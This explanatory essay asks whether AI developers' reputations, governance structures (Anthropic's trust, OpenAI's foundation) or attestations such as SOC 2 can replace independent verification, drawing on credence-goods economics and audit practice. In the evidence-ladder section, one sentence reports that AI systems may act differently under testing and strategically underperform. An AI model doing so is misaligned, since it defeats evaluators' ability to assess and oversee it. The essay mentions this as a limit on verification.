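# Can an AI developer's reputation or certificates replace verifiable safety practices?

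## What is being judged, and what counts as evidence

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They also decide how to test a model for dangerous abilities, how to prevent misuse, how to guard it against theft and when to release it. Most of that work happens out of public view. Outsiders who have to decide whether to trust a developer therefore rely on what they can see, such as its founders, legal form, public promises and certificates.

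A *provenance signal* is a fact about who made a system, or how others regard the maker, offered as evidence that the system is safe. Some signals concern *pedigree*, the maker's origins and standing, which includes its founders, staff, mission, corporate form, backers, home country and reputation. Others are *attestations*, formal statements by the company or an outside examiner that certain controls are in place or that the company meets certain standards. A *certification* is an attestation by an outside body that results in a pass and a visible badge. *Verification* is direct checking of a safety claim by someone independent who has enough access to discover if it is false. People disagree about how far provenance signals can replace verification. Some think a developer with the right people and record has earned trust, some would settle for a certificate from a credible body, and others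 accept only an examination of the practices themselves.

A hospital's software buyer choosing a model to summarise patient notes can learn a fair amount about everyday quality. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), benchmarks of how often models make things up are widely available, and reviewers document how reliably models write code. But commentators think a full risk evaluation is extremely difficult for business customers, because the systems are complex, their training data is opaque and they change fast. For a high-stakes use, the buyer would want a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough to build into a larger system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers do not currently give customers such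 documents.

A citizen whose bank, doctor and tax office all use the model sees less than the buyer and did not choose it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) makes the general point about computer security that people implicitly trust a system by using it, and that they have less choice about doing so the more essential the system is to modern life.

A regulator, with staff and legal powers, might expect to see much more. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits with deep access to company information. But the paper also found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and that testing with greater access usually ran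 under confidential contracts whose terms regulators rarely saw.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson's 1970 classification included search goods and experience goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, since a shopper can inspect them before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, since the drinker learns its quality afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added *credence goods*, which are goods or services whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after using them.

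Car repair is the usual example. The mechanic recommends a new part, the owner pays, and the car runs. The owner can see that the problem is gone, but not whether a cheaper repair would have worked, or even whether the mechanic fitted the part. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, trace the trouble to two causes. The seller knows things the buyer does not, and having one seller both diagnose and fix the problem is cheaper, so the person who says what is needed also profits from supplying it.

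Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways a seller can exploit a customer who knows less. The seller can do too little (undertreatment), do more than the problem requires (overtreatment), or bill for work nobody did (overcharging). They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is what one would expect if patients who know less get more treatment than they need, but it does not prove that surgeons cheat, because doctors' families may differ from other people in health or in their willingness to have surgery.

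AI safety has the same structure as car repair. A developer judges how dangerous its own model might be, decides how much safeguarding it needs, and then supplies the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, because the company that judges whether a system is too risky to release is also competing on speed and market position. The main worry is undertreatment, meaning too little testing or safeguards that are too weak. AI safety is also a harder case than car repair, for several reasons.

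The car owner at least learns whether the car runs, but a model that answers well all year may still be unsafe, because the failures that matter most may be rare. Suppose the hospital runs 10,000 queries without a serious error. Even if those queries are typical of later ones, the clean record rules out (at 95% confidence) only serious error rates above about 3 in 10,000. It is almost no evidence about a failure that occurs once in ten million queries, or only when a skilled attacker tries to cause it.

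Much of the harm would also fall on people who bought nothing. If a criminal uses a model to break into a water company, the water company's customers suffer, while a hospital that subscribes to the same model may never hear of it. The model's customers have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers. A powerful model can also cause harm before anyone buys it, since its developer can run it internally or lose it to thieves.

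The product also keeps changing after someone has judged it, because developers adjust the model, the software around it and the tools it can use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", and they describe most current assessments as one-off snapshots.

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, distinguish "credence attributes", which outsiders can detect only through repeated observation or at great cost, from "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot detect at all without inside information. Whether a system is biased or holds up against rare threats is a credence attribute, and how thoroughly the developer tested it is a Potemkin attribute. An organised group with enough data could, in time, work out a system's bias from its outputs, but not whether the safety team had two months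 for its tests or two days. Food labels have the same problem, because an organic carrot looks like any other carrot. Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2005), in *The Reliability of Certification*, conclude that in the long run only a reliable control procedure can reduce the risk of scandal.

### A ladder of evidence

Some kinds of evidence about a developer require an outsider to take more on trust than others. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, using the example claim that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

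| Kind of evidence | Example | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pedigree | The founders have a name for taking security seriously | That their record carries over to this company and this model |
| The company's own statement | A published policy describes strict access controls | That staff follow the policy and the company reports candidly |
| Outside attestation | An accounting firm issues a SOC 2 report on the company's security controls | That the examiner was able and independent, and looked at the controls that matter |
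| Direct verification | Independent testers with inside access try to take the weights | That the testers were skilled, and that little has changed since |
| Outcomes | Years pass without a theft | That someone would have noticed a theft, and that the future will resemble the past |

Financial auditors use a similar ranking. It appears in *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. Under the standard, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained second-hand. Asking the company's staff is never enough on its own to show that a control works.

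Evidence in the middle of the ladder trades off access against independence. A developer knows what it did but has an interest in presenting it well. Outside critics have no such interest but often lack the access needed to assess the risk. Verification ranks above both because it requires both independence and access.

Outcomes come last in the table because safety is ultimately about what happens. For rare and severe failures, they are also the evidence most likely to arrive too late. For example, the United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a 1937 drug disaster killed more than 100 people.

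The order is a rule of thumb, since a rushed test by outsiders with poor access can be worth less than a careful attestation. Even good verification can miss things. The PCAOB cautions that watching a procedure shows only how people perform it at that moment, and that they may perform it differently because someone is watching. An AI system may also behave differently when tested, and Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to underperform strategically.

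### How far a signal should move a judgement

A signal is informative to the extent that careful developers show it more often than careless ones. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the share of careful developers that show the signal divided by the share of careless developers that show it, and Bayes' rule turns it into an update:

odds after seeing the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

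Suppose that 50 of 100 developers are careful and 50 are careless. (The numbers are invented, and real developers do not divide so neatly.) If 90% of the careful ones and 70% of the careless ones publish an impressive safety policy, then 45 careful and 35 careless developers have one. Careful developers are about 1.3 times as likely as careless ones to publish such a policy (the likelihood ratio, 90/70). Knowing only that a developer has one raises the chance that it is careful from 50% to 45 in 80, or about 56%.

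Now suppose 90% of careful developers pass an independent test, but only 10% of careless ones do. Of the 50 developers that pass, 45 are careful, so passing raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to 90%. The likelihood ratio is 9. Careful developers are as likely to pass the test as to publish the policy, so the difference in the strength of the evidence comes entirely from how many careless developers do each. Judging the evidence therefore requires knowing how easily an irresponsible company could look the same, as well as how responsible companies behave.

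A signal that is weak evidence when present can still be useful when it is missing. In the example, 5 careful and 15 careless developers have no policy, so lacking one lowers the chance that a developer is careful to 25%. Having a policy changes that chance much less. Something similar may hold for any badge that nearly everyone has.

The chance that a developer is careful also depends on how common careful developers are to begin with. If only one in five is careful, the policy raises that chance from 20% to 24%, and passing the test raises it to 69%.

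Several weak signals can together match a strong one if they are independent. It would take nine independent signals with a ratio of 90/70 to match the one test. But the signals that developers offer are seldom independent. A safety-minded founder, a mission statement about safety and a reputation for caring about safety may all rest on the same few facts about the same few people. Under a PCAOB rule that applies here, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

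We need evidence to determine where real signals fall on this scale, but there is reason to suspect that many have a ratio near 1, the point at which a signal carries no information. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), companies that invest heavily in safety "cannot reliably distinguish their products from those that merely claim responsibility". The ratio can fall below 1 if careless companies want a badge more than careful ones do.

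### Predicting safety and causing it

If developers with a certain certificate suffer fewer security breaches, the work of earning it may have made them more secure. Alternatively, rich, well-run companies may tend to have both certificates and good security staff, and the certificate itself may have changed nothing. The likelihood ratio is the same under both explanations.

Whether the difference matters depends on the decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue in *Prediction Policy Problems* that some policy problems require a good prediction but no causal knowledge. The hospital buyer choosing between two developers faces such a problem. If certified developers have fewer breaches, for whatever reason, the certificate helps the buyer choose the safer developer. A regulator considering making the certificate compulsory needs to know whether obtaining it makes developers safer,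 because forcing a badly run company to obtain one will not give it good security staff. The rule could also make the certificate a weaker predictor. Once careless developers hold it too, its likelihood ratio drops towards 1, unless earning it has made them more careful.

A practice can also improve safety without helping a buyer choose between developers. For example, if every developer encrypts its model weights, encryption may prevent many thefts without setting any developer apart.

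Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, a certificate for environmental management. Certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and companies with those practices had better environmental results. Cihon and colleagues take this as a sign that well-designed certification can change what companies do. But the studies found correlations, and the same review mentions work in which companies with higher revenues adopted certification more substantively because they had the resources, so money may explain some of the effect.

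They also describe two ways a certificate can have no effect. In *symbol-substance decoupling*, a company holds the certificate without meeting its criteria, which tighter inspection can fix. In *means-ends decoupling*, the company meets the criteria but the problem remains because the criteria were wrong, so tighter inspection can't fix it.

### Replacing a check, or adding to one

If the hospital skips its own security review because the vendor holds a certificate, it is using the certificate as a *substitute* for verification. If it uses the certificate to decide which vendors to examine first or which parts of the review to shorten, the certificate is a *complement*. A substitute has to meet a much higher standard. For example, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 is good enough for deciding which vendors to review first, but it is a poor reason to leave a severe risk unexamined.

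Trust and checking can also strengthen each other. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, models an expert who recommends a treatment to a customer, who can then pay for information to check the advice. When checking costs too much, the customer gains nothing from the market because wasteful refusals cancel out the benefit. The customer also gains nothing when checking is free, because the expert captures all the gains through the price. When checking is affordable but not free, the expert can build credibility and both sides benefit. This is only one stylised model, but in it a reputation for honesty depends on the customer's ability to check.

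Medical software changes faster than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can easily follow with device-by-device reviews, so in 2017 the agency began piloting a different route. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, published by RAPS, describes this route as clearing products according to how much regulators trust the manufacturer. FDA staff appraised the culture, processes and performance data of the nine participating companies, and explored how much of the usual product review such an appraisal could replace.

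An appraisal of a company could replace some of the review of its individual products. The FDA's closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), found that information about how a company develops software could serve for several of its products at once. But appraisals could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and these reviews were especially valuable for riskier and novel devices. The agency also wanted further development before it could say which low-risk devices might rely on an appraisal alone.

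The FDA concluded that people reviewing a product should get either a bare statement that the company had qualified, with no further review of the appraisal expected, or the full appraisal report to study alongside the product. Summaries more detailed than the statement but shorter than the report "prompted more questions than they answered".

The pilot was small, few devices were available for it, and the early appraisals had no fixed criteria. These conclusions therefore rest on the agency's experience of reviewing products rather than on any count of patients harmed. The FDA suggested appraising companies at every level of risk in future and using the results to shorten product reviews. Those reviews would then focus on cybersecurity, clinical data and anything else an appraisal of the company cannot reveal.

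## The case for judging developers by reputation and pedigree

The FDA's pilot rested on the idea that a company's habits carry over from one product to the next. People who would trust an AI developer because of its reputation go further and think that a developer with the right people and purpose will usually act carefully whether or not anyone is watching.

An AI developer's pedigree includes its founders, legal form and home country. Most of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and built the new company's identity around safety. Some developers answer to a nonprofit. Others are *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. A developer's home country determines which courts can make it answer questions and which government could pressure it.

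AI developers appeal to their own reputation and pedigree. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study of how AI companies' legal structures relate to their missions, notes that OpenAI's charter declares a primary fiduciary duty to humanity. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it described its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Some outsiders also admire Anthropic's structure. In *Neela Hummel on Anthropic* (2026), on the website How Is Incorruptible Going?, Hummel, a financial planner, says she likes that it separates "economics and stewardship", so that the people who profit are not the ones who choose most of the board.

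A mission may also change who works at a company. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled organisations whose staff care about the purpose of the work. In their model, staff who share the employer's purpose need less bonus pay to work hard. This matters for safety testing because it is hard to pay someone for finding problems that nobody else could have found.

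Defenders of this view also doubt that outsiders could do better. Many of the people who understand how to train and test the largest models work for the companies that build them. An auditor who knows less than the staff may approve something dangerous and make everyone more confident in it, and each outsider with deep access increases the risk that secrets leak. This is a serious objection to bad audits, but government testers have already found safety problems that developers then fixed, so the skill exists outside the companies, even if it is scarce.

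### Reputation as a bond

In the economic argument, self-interest can be enough to make a seller keep its promises. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a seller would keep a promise that no court will enforce. In their model, customers pay a price above cost, and the seller earns that margin only as long as they keep coming back. The future margins work like a bond that the seller forfeits if caught cheating.

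Suppose that doing the work properly this year costs $50 million more than doing it badly, and that the interest rate is 10%. A margin of $5 million a year, continuing indefinitely, is worth $50 million today, so any larger margin makes honesty pay. That is a modest price for good behaviour. But Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers discover poor quality once they have used the product, and that they tell each other. Buyers of a credence good may never discover it. More generally:

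margin needed per year = interest rate × saving ÷ chance of discovery

With a 2% chance of discovery, the margin has to be fifty times as large, or $250 million a year.

A developer can apply the same reasoning to a single decision. Cutting a corner fails to pay only if

chance of discovery × value of lost business > saving

Suppose that skipping a round of tests saves $50 million, that exposure would cost $2 billion in lost business, and that the chance of exposure is 2%. (These numbers are invented too.) The expected loss is $40 million, so a developer that cares only about money skips the tests and gains $10 million on average. It would run the tests if the chance of exposure were above 2.5%, or if exposure would cost more than $2.5 billion.

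The largest developers have far more than that to lose. KSL put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. If a scandal cut that by 1%, the loss would be $15 billion, and a discovery chance of about 1 in 300 would be enough to deter the company from skipping the $50 million tests. Anthropic's reputation for safety also appears to bring in customers. The investment site inter.capital lists the company's legal form, its trust and its safety research among its selling points in regulated industries.

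However, the savings from skipping tests grow with the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If skipping a month of tests brought in even a tenth of a month's revenue, the saving would be $560 million, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 3.7% to deter the company. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A company that believes this has less reason to go slowly to protect its future business, since it might lose that business by going slowly.

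The bond also covers only the harms that customers would punish, which may leave out most harm to people who bought nothing.

### Who would find out

The natural reply is that 2% is too low, because many employees may know that the company skipped a test, and a journalist needs only one of them to talk. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of speaking out and being believed, independently of the others. With 20 such people, the chance of discovery is 9.5% and the expected loss is $191 million, so the company runs the tests. With four people, the chance is only 2%, but six are enough to make the company run them.

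The reply therefore works well when many people can see the company cutting corners, such as by setting a launch date that leaves the safety team two days instead of two months, but badly when three executives privately decide how to interpret an ambiguous test result. Published policies help here, even though careless companies can publish them as easily as careful ones. An employee who can point to a broken written commitment can make a much clearer complaint than one who merely thinks the testing was inadequate.

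However, employees do not act independently. They have similar contracts, often own shares, and may believe in the mission. That belief could make them quicker to object or more protective of the company.

During OpenAI's boardroom crisis, staff took management's side against the board that was supposed to oversee it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts how the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman returned, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety, so the episode does not show that staff would hide a safety failure. Controlled experiments are needed to test whether reputation keeps sellers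 honest in general.

### Signals that cost the careless more

The argument so far has assumed that all developers care equally about money, but some might run the tests even at a loss. Buyers would then need to recognise them. *Job Market Signaling* (Michael Spence, 1973) describes when that is possible. In Spence's model, employers cannot see who is able, but able people find schooling easier. If the difference is large enough, only able people will stay in school, and employers can sensibly pay graduates more. The degree predicts ability even if the student learned nothing useful.

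Suppose a reputation for care is worth $100 million to any developer. If a commitment costs a careful developer $60 million and a careless one $150 million, only the careful one gains by making it, so the commitment distinguishes them. If the costs are $60 million and $80 million, both make it and the signal carries no information. Even an expensive signal is worthless unless it costs careless developers enough more to deter them. Home country, for example, is hard to change, but equally hard for careful and careless companies.

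Giving an outside body the power to stop a release looks more promising, because a careful developer expects this to happen rarely, while a careless one expects to have releases stopped.

*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hansmann, 1980) offers a related explanation of why nonprofits are common where buyers cannot judge what they are getting. The law bars the people who control a nonprofit from keeping its surplus for themselves, so they have less to gain by cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic have each borrowed part of this idea.

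### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, describes two bodies that together choose the whole board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be an independent group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold a controlling vote on most other matters through a jointly owned company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the company's five classes of share.

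| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
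| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Public investors cannot outvote the founders however many shares they buy, and issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' majority. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the public vote. The founders' majority lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, according to KSL, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a board slower to replace. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not one of the seven, as Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

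The trust's power over any particular model is indirect. It chooses directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives and their staff decide how to build and release Claude. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

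Some of the trust's other powers were hard to assess in the weeks before the filing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and that trustees elect their own successors. But the trust agreement was not public, nor was a voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust can appoint. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, also reported that the trust could block major decisions under undisclosed terms.

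### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's structure sets clearer rules for releases. Since October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. As Stokel-Walker explains, a memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. Under the same memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Because a state official is a party to these terms, they are harder to drop quietly than a policy on a website.

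Management still makes the first decision. An internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a designated alternate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee would have to overrule that decision to stop a release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, although the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not. Hansmann's restriction on taking profits applies to the foundation but not to the investors and employees who own most of the rest of the business. The foundation also has more to spend when the business does well, whereas Anthropic's trust holds a share that pays nothing.

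### Which parts are hard to fake or undo

Mission statements are nearly free. Lévesque notes how similar those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are, although their parent companies' legal structures differ.

A developer can easily become a public benefit corporation. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* notes that Elon Musk's xAI has been one, and calls the form "ethics-washing". That is a little unfair, because the status gives directors legal cover to put safety ahead of profit, but it does not make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not customers or bystanders, can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests.

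The founders' controlling vote is difficult to undo, but it is weak evidence of safety. Founders like to keep control whatever they intend to do with it, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares is more unusual. It would leave each of them with roughly $4 billion out of $21 billion at the expected valuation. This weakens the personal motive to chase profit, though a founder who wants to give money away still has more to give when the share price rises. The founders would also keep their say over the controlling vote even after giving away almost all their stock.

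The trust's control of a majority of the board is the most informative part of Anthropic's structure, because a founder who planned to cut corners would have good reason to avoid it, and changing it requires agreement from several parties. Mowshowitz concludes, however, that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so in a serious dispute the trust may need the staff's support, which OpenAI's board lacked in 2023. The arrangement is also weaker evidence of the founders' intentions if the trustees are lenient. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the four now serving come from global health, national security, central banking and physics. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body.

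Lévesque is more pessimistic about all these structures, and concludes that the companies ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. That claim is about how the companies behave, so it cannot be tested by reading their charters. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". An outsider who relies on the trust is still relying on pedigree, the trustees' as well as the founders'. The trustees do have one advantage over any customer, because the directors they appoint can ask to see the test results.

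## The case for accepting certificates and attestations

Unlike a director, a customer of an AI company usually cannot ask to see its test results. Attestation addresses this: the company lets one outside examiner inspect records that customers never see, and the examiner reports to all the customers.

Cloud computing shows the appeal of attestations. *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* (Schoenfeld, 2020) gives the example of Capital One, a bank that keeps account balances on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The bank and its auditors need to know that AWS handles those balances properly, and AWS's other customers need similar assurance. Letting each of them inspect its systems would disrupt AWS considerably, so AWS pays the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine the systems and report to its customers.

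Suppose a supplier with 1,000 customers pays $900,000 for such an examination. At $300 an hour, that buys 3,000 hours of work. If the customers split the same sum and inspected separately, each would have $900, enough for three hours. Many would not do even that, because each would gain by waiting for another customer to do the work. When the supplier pays and recovers the cost through its prices, no customer can avoid contributing. A single examiner bound by confidentiality is also less likely to leak secrets than a thousand inspectors.

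Brundage and colleagues make the same argument for the deeper AI audits they propose. They expect shared assessments to help most where buyers lack safety expertise, as the hospital choosing a model for its patient notes probably does. They also see a legal benefit, because the standard of care for using AI is unsettled and a hospital that relied on a recognised independent assessment could later show that it had acted reasonably. This legal benefit does not depend on whether the assessment protects patients.

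### How a SOC 2 examination works

The attestation software buyers ask for most often is a *SOC 2* report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a service company's controls over security and related matters. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created the family of SOC reports in 2011. Before then, according to Schoenfeld, auditors stretched an older standard to cover customers' data, and companies called themselves "certified" under it. OpenAI's *Security Measures*, part of its contract terms, still refers to "SOC 2 Type II certification audits", although a SOC 2 examination ends in an accountant's opinion rather than a certificate.

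The company being examined chooses whether the examination covers the whole business, one subsidiary, one function or a few systems. It can also leave a supplier's controls out of its description by using the *carve-out* method, described in *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). An AI developer that rents its computers from a cloud provider could do this, and its customers would then need the cloud provider's report as well.

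The AICPA's *trust services criteria* set the standard for the examination and fall under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses which others to add. The criteria are broad. Those for availability, for example, cover whether a company has controls that keep its system accessible, but set no minimum level of performance.

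Management then describes the system, lists its controls and signs an assertion that the description is fair and the controls work. The accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls provide "reasonable assurance" that the company met its service commitments and system requirements. The company sets those commitments itself, so a company that promises to tell customers about a breach within thirty days can receive the same clean opinion as one that promises to do so within three.

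Auditors then run tests that go further than asking management whether all is well. In reports that Schoenfeld read, one auditor checked two-factor login by interviewing the system managers and then inspecting the remote access settings. Another watched an engineer try to log in to a machine without permission. To check that programmers kept unfinished code away from live systems, an auditor traced how each change in a large sample had moved from development to live systems.

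If a control fails a test, for example because a former employee's account stayed open for a month, the auditor records an *exception*. If the failures are serious enough, the auditor qualifies the opinion or gives an adverse one. But an exception does not always change the opinion, because the auditor may judge that it was minor or that another control made up for it. A customer who reads only the opinion can therefore miss a failure recorded later in the report.

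A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period. If a company switched on two-factor login a week before the examination, a Type 1 report dated that week could list no problems, while a Type 2 report on the previous year should show that the control was missing for most of it. arc42's *SOC 2*, a software-quality reference page, gives the usual period as six to twelve months. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's two latest reports cover the first half of 2025 and the year to June 30, 2026, with no gap between them.

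Even a Type 2 report relies on samples. Suppose a company approved 400 requests for access to customer data in a year, and the auditor checked 25 and found nothing wrong. At 95% confidence, that rules out only a failure rate above about 11%, or some 43 bad approvals. This is useful evidence that the company usually follows its procedure, but poor evidence that nobody gained improper access, and one such person may be enough to steal a model. Schoenfeld notes that SOC audits do not guarantee against breaches, and that audit firms typically cannot be held liable for one unless they were negligent.

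Members of the public rarely see a SOC 2 report. It is meant for customers, business partners and regulators who understand the system, and companies often release it only under a confidentiality agreement. Some companies told Schoenfeld that he would need a corporate account to get theirs. A company can also pay for a shorter version, called SOC 3, which anyone can read. It gives the accountant's conclusion but omits the detailed tests and results, so a person whose bank uses the model would not see the exceptions.

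### Why auditors give such blunt opinions

A reader might reasonably want more than a standard sentence or two from an auditor who spent 3,000 hours inside a company. Schoenfeld uses a 1990 argument by the economist David Kreps to explain why such a short statement can still be trusted. An auditor stays honest partly to protect its reputation with future readers, just as a seller stays honest to protect its future margins. But this only works if readers can tell whether the auditor has kept to its usual standard.

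When an auditor commits to a fixed procedure and a few standard opinions, people can compare this year's work with last year's and recognise a lapse more easily. If every audit instead required a fresh, detailed judgement, no two would be comparable, because business conditions keep changing. A surprising verdict might mean that the auditor had become lenient, or only that the client was unusual.

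The drawback is that the opinion leaves out much of what a particular reader wants to know. Schoenfeld sees this as a reason for audits beyond the financial one, since an opinion written for investors gives a customer little information about data security. A full SOC 2 report restores some of the detail by listing the tests and their results, but the badge on a company's website omits it. Kreps's reasoning also suggests that an AI safety certifier would be drawn towards checking whether the company ran the tests listed in its policy, because the certifier can apply that rule in the same way every year. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release takes a fresh judgement each time, and outsiders would struggle to tell an honest mistake from a favour to the company.

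### What companies pay, and what that proves

Companies buy these examinations voluntarily, which is some evidence that they are valuable. Schoenfeld looked for SOC reports from the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, as it stood in mid-2019. He checked each company's website and, if he found no report there, asked its investor relations department. He found that 146 of the 500, or 29%, had one. The reports were concentrated among companies that handle other people's data. In information technology, 42 of 68 companies had a report, compared with 2 of 28 in materials, which includes mining and chemicals. One report on AWS listed 92 controls.

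Companies with SOC reports paid their auditors an average of $2.8 million a year for work outside the main financial audit, compared with just under $1 million for companies without them. Much of that gap reflects size, because the companies with reports were more than twice as large by assets. After adjusting for size, industry, debt, profitability and other factors, Schoenfeld estimated that a SOC audit was associated with about $900,000 a year in extra fees, an increase of about 70%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed that it paid $6.2 million in 2018. Schoenfeld's estimate combines SOC 2 with SOC 1, a related report on controls that affect customers' financial statements, so it is not the price a young AI company would pay for a SOC 2.

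A later summary of the research, Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, treats the fee as the audit's minimum value to the company. If managers buy an audit only when they expect its benefits to exceed its costs, a company that pays $900,000 must expect to gain at least that much. The companies in the sample paid accountants about $1.3 million a year for tax services, so by this measure they valued a SOC audit almost as much as those services.

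The floor applies to what the audit is worth to the company that buys it, and that company may mainly want the sale. Suppose a developer would lose a $5 million contract without a SOC 2 report. Paying $900,000 for one is sensible even if the examination changes nothing about how the developer protects data. Its customers may not care about that either. Schoenfeld points out that some of them need a supplier's report to get through their own financial audits, and that rules may require governments to ask for one. A report can also be worth buying just because every competitor has one. In Spence's model, a student gains from a degree that taught nothing, and a company may likewise gain from an audit that doesn't improve its security. We have to look at breaches to learn whether the audits make data safer.

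Still, the fees suggest that SOC reporting takes substantial work. If the estimate is right, accountants spend thousands of hours on it. Schoenfeld also found no link between having a SOC report and the fee for the financial audit, which suggests that auditors are not simply charging twice for the same work.

### What the leading developers hold

AI developers that sell to businesses hold much the same attestations. Two are certifications against standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, and ISO 42001 covers how it manages AI. The fourth item in the table below, a *business associate agreement*, is a contract rather than an attestation or certificate. A vendor signs it before handling health data for an organisation covered by HIPAA, the US law on the privacy and security of such data.

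The entries come from the companies' own pages: OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, an Anthropic help page, Google Cloud's compliance table for its Gemini products, and xAI's *Security* (2026). xAI now trades as SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI).

| Developer | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Type 2 | Yes | Yes | Agreement available |
| Anthropic | Types 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Agreement available |
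| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Listed as compliant |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | Type 2 | Shown only under a confidentiality agreement, if held | Shown only under a confidentiality agreement, if held | Case by case |

A hospital comparing these four developers learns almost nothing from SOC 2 about which of them tests its models more carefully, because all four have it. A SOC 2 report may still help the hospital rule out a start-up that has never had an independent audit. SpaceXSI's position on health data differs slightly from the others. Its *Enterprise FAQs* offers to support HIPAA compliance only "under some circumstances", and asks customers to fill in a questionnaire first.

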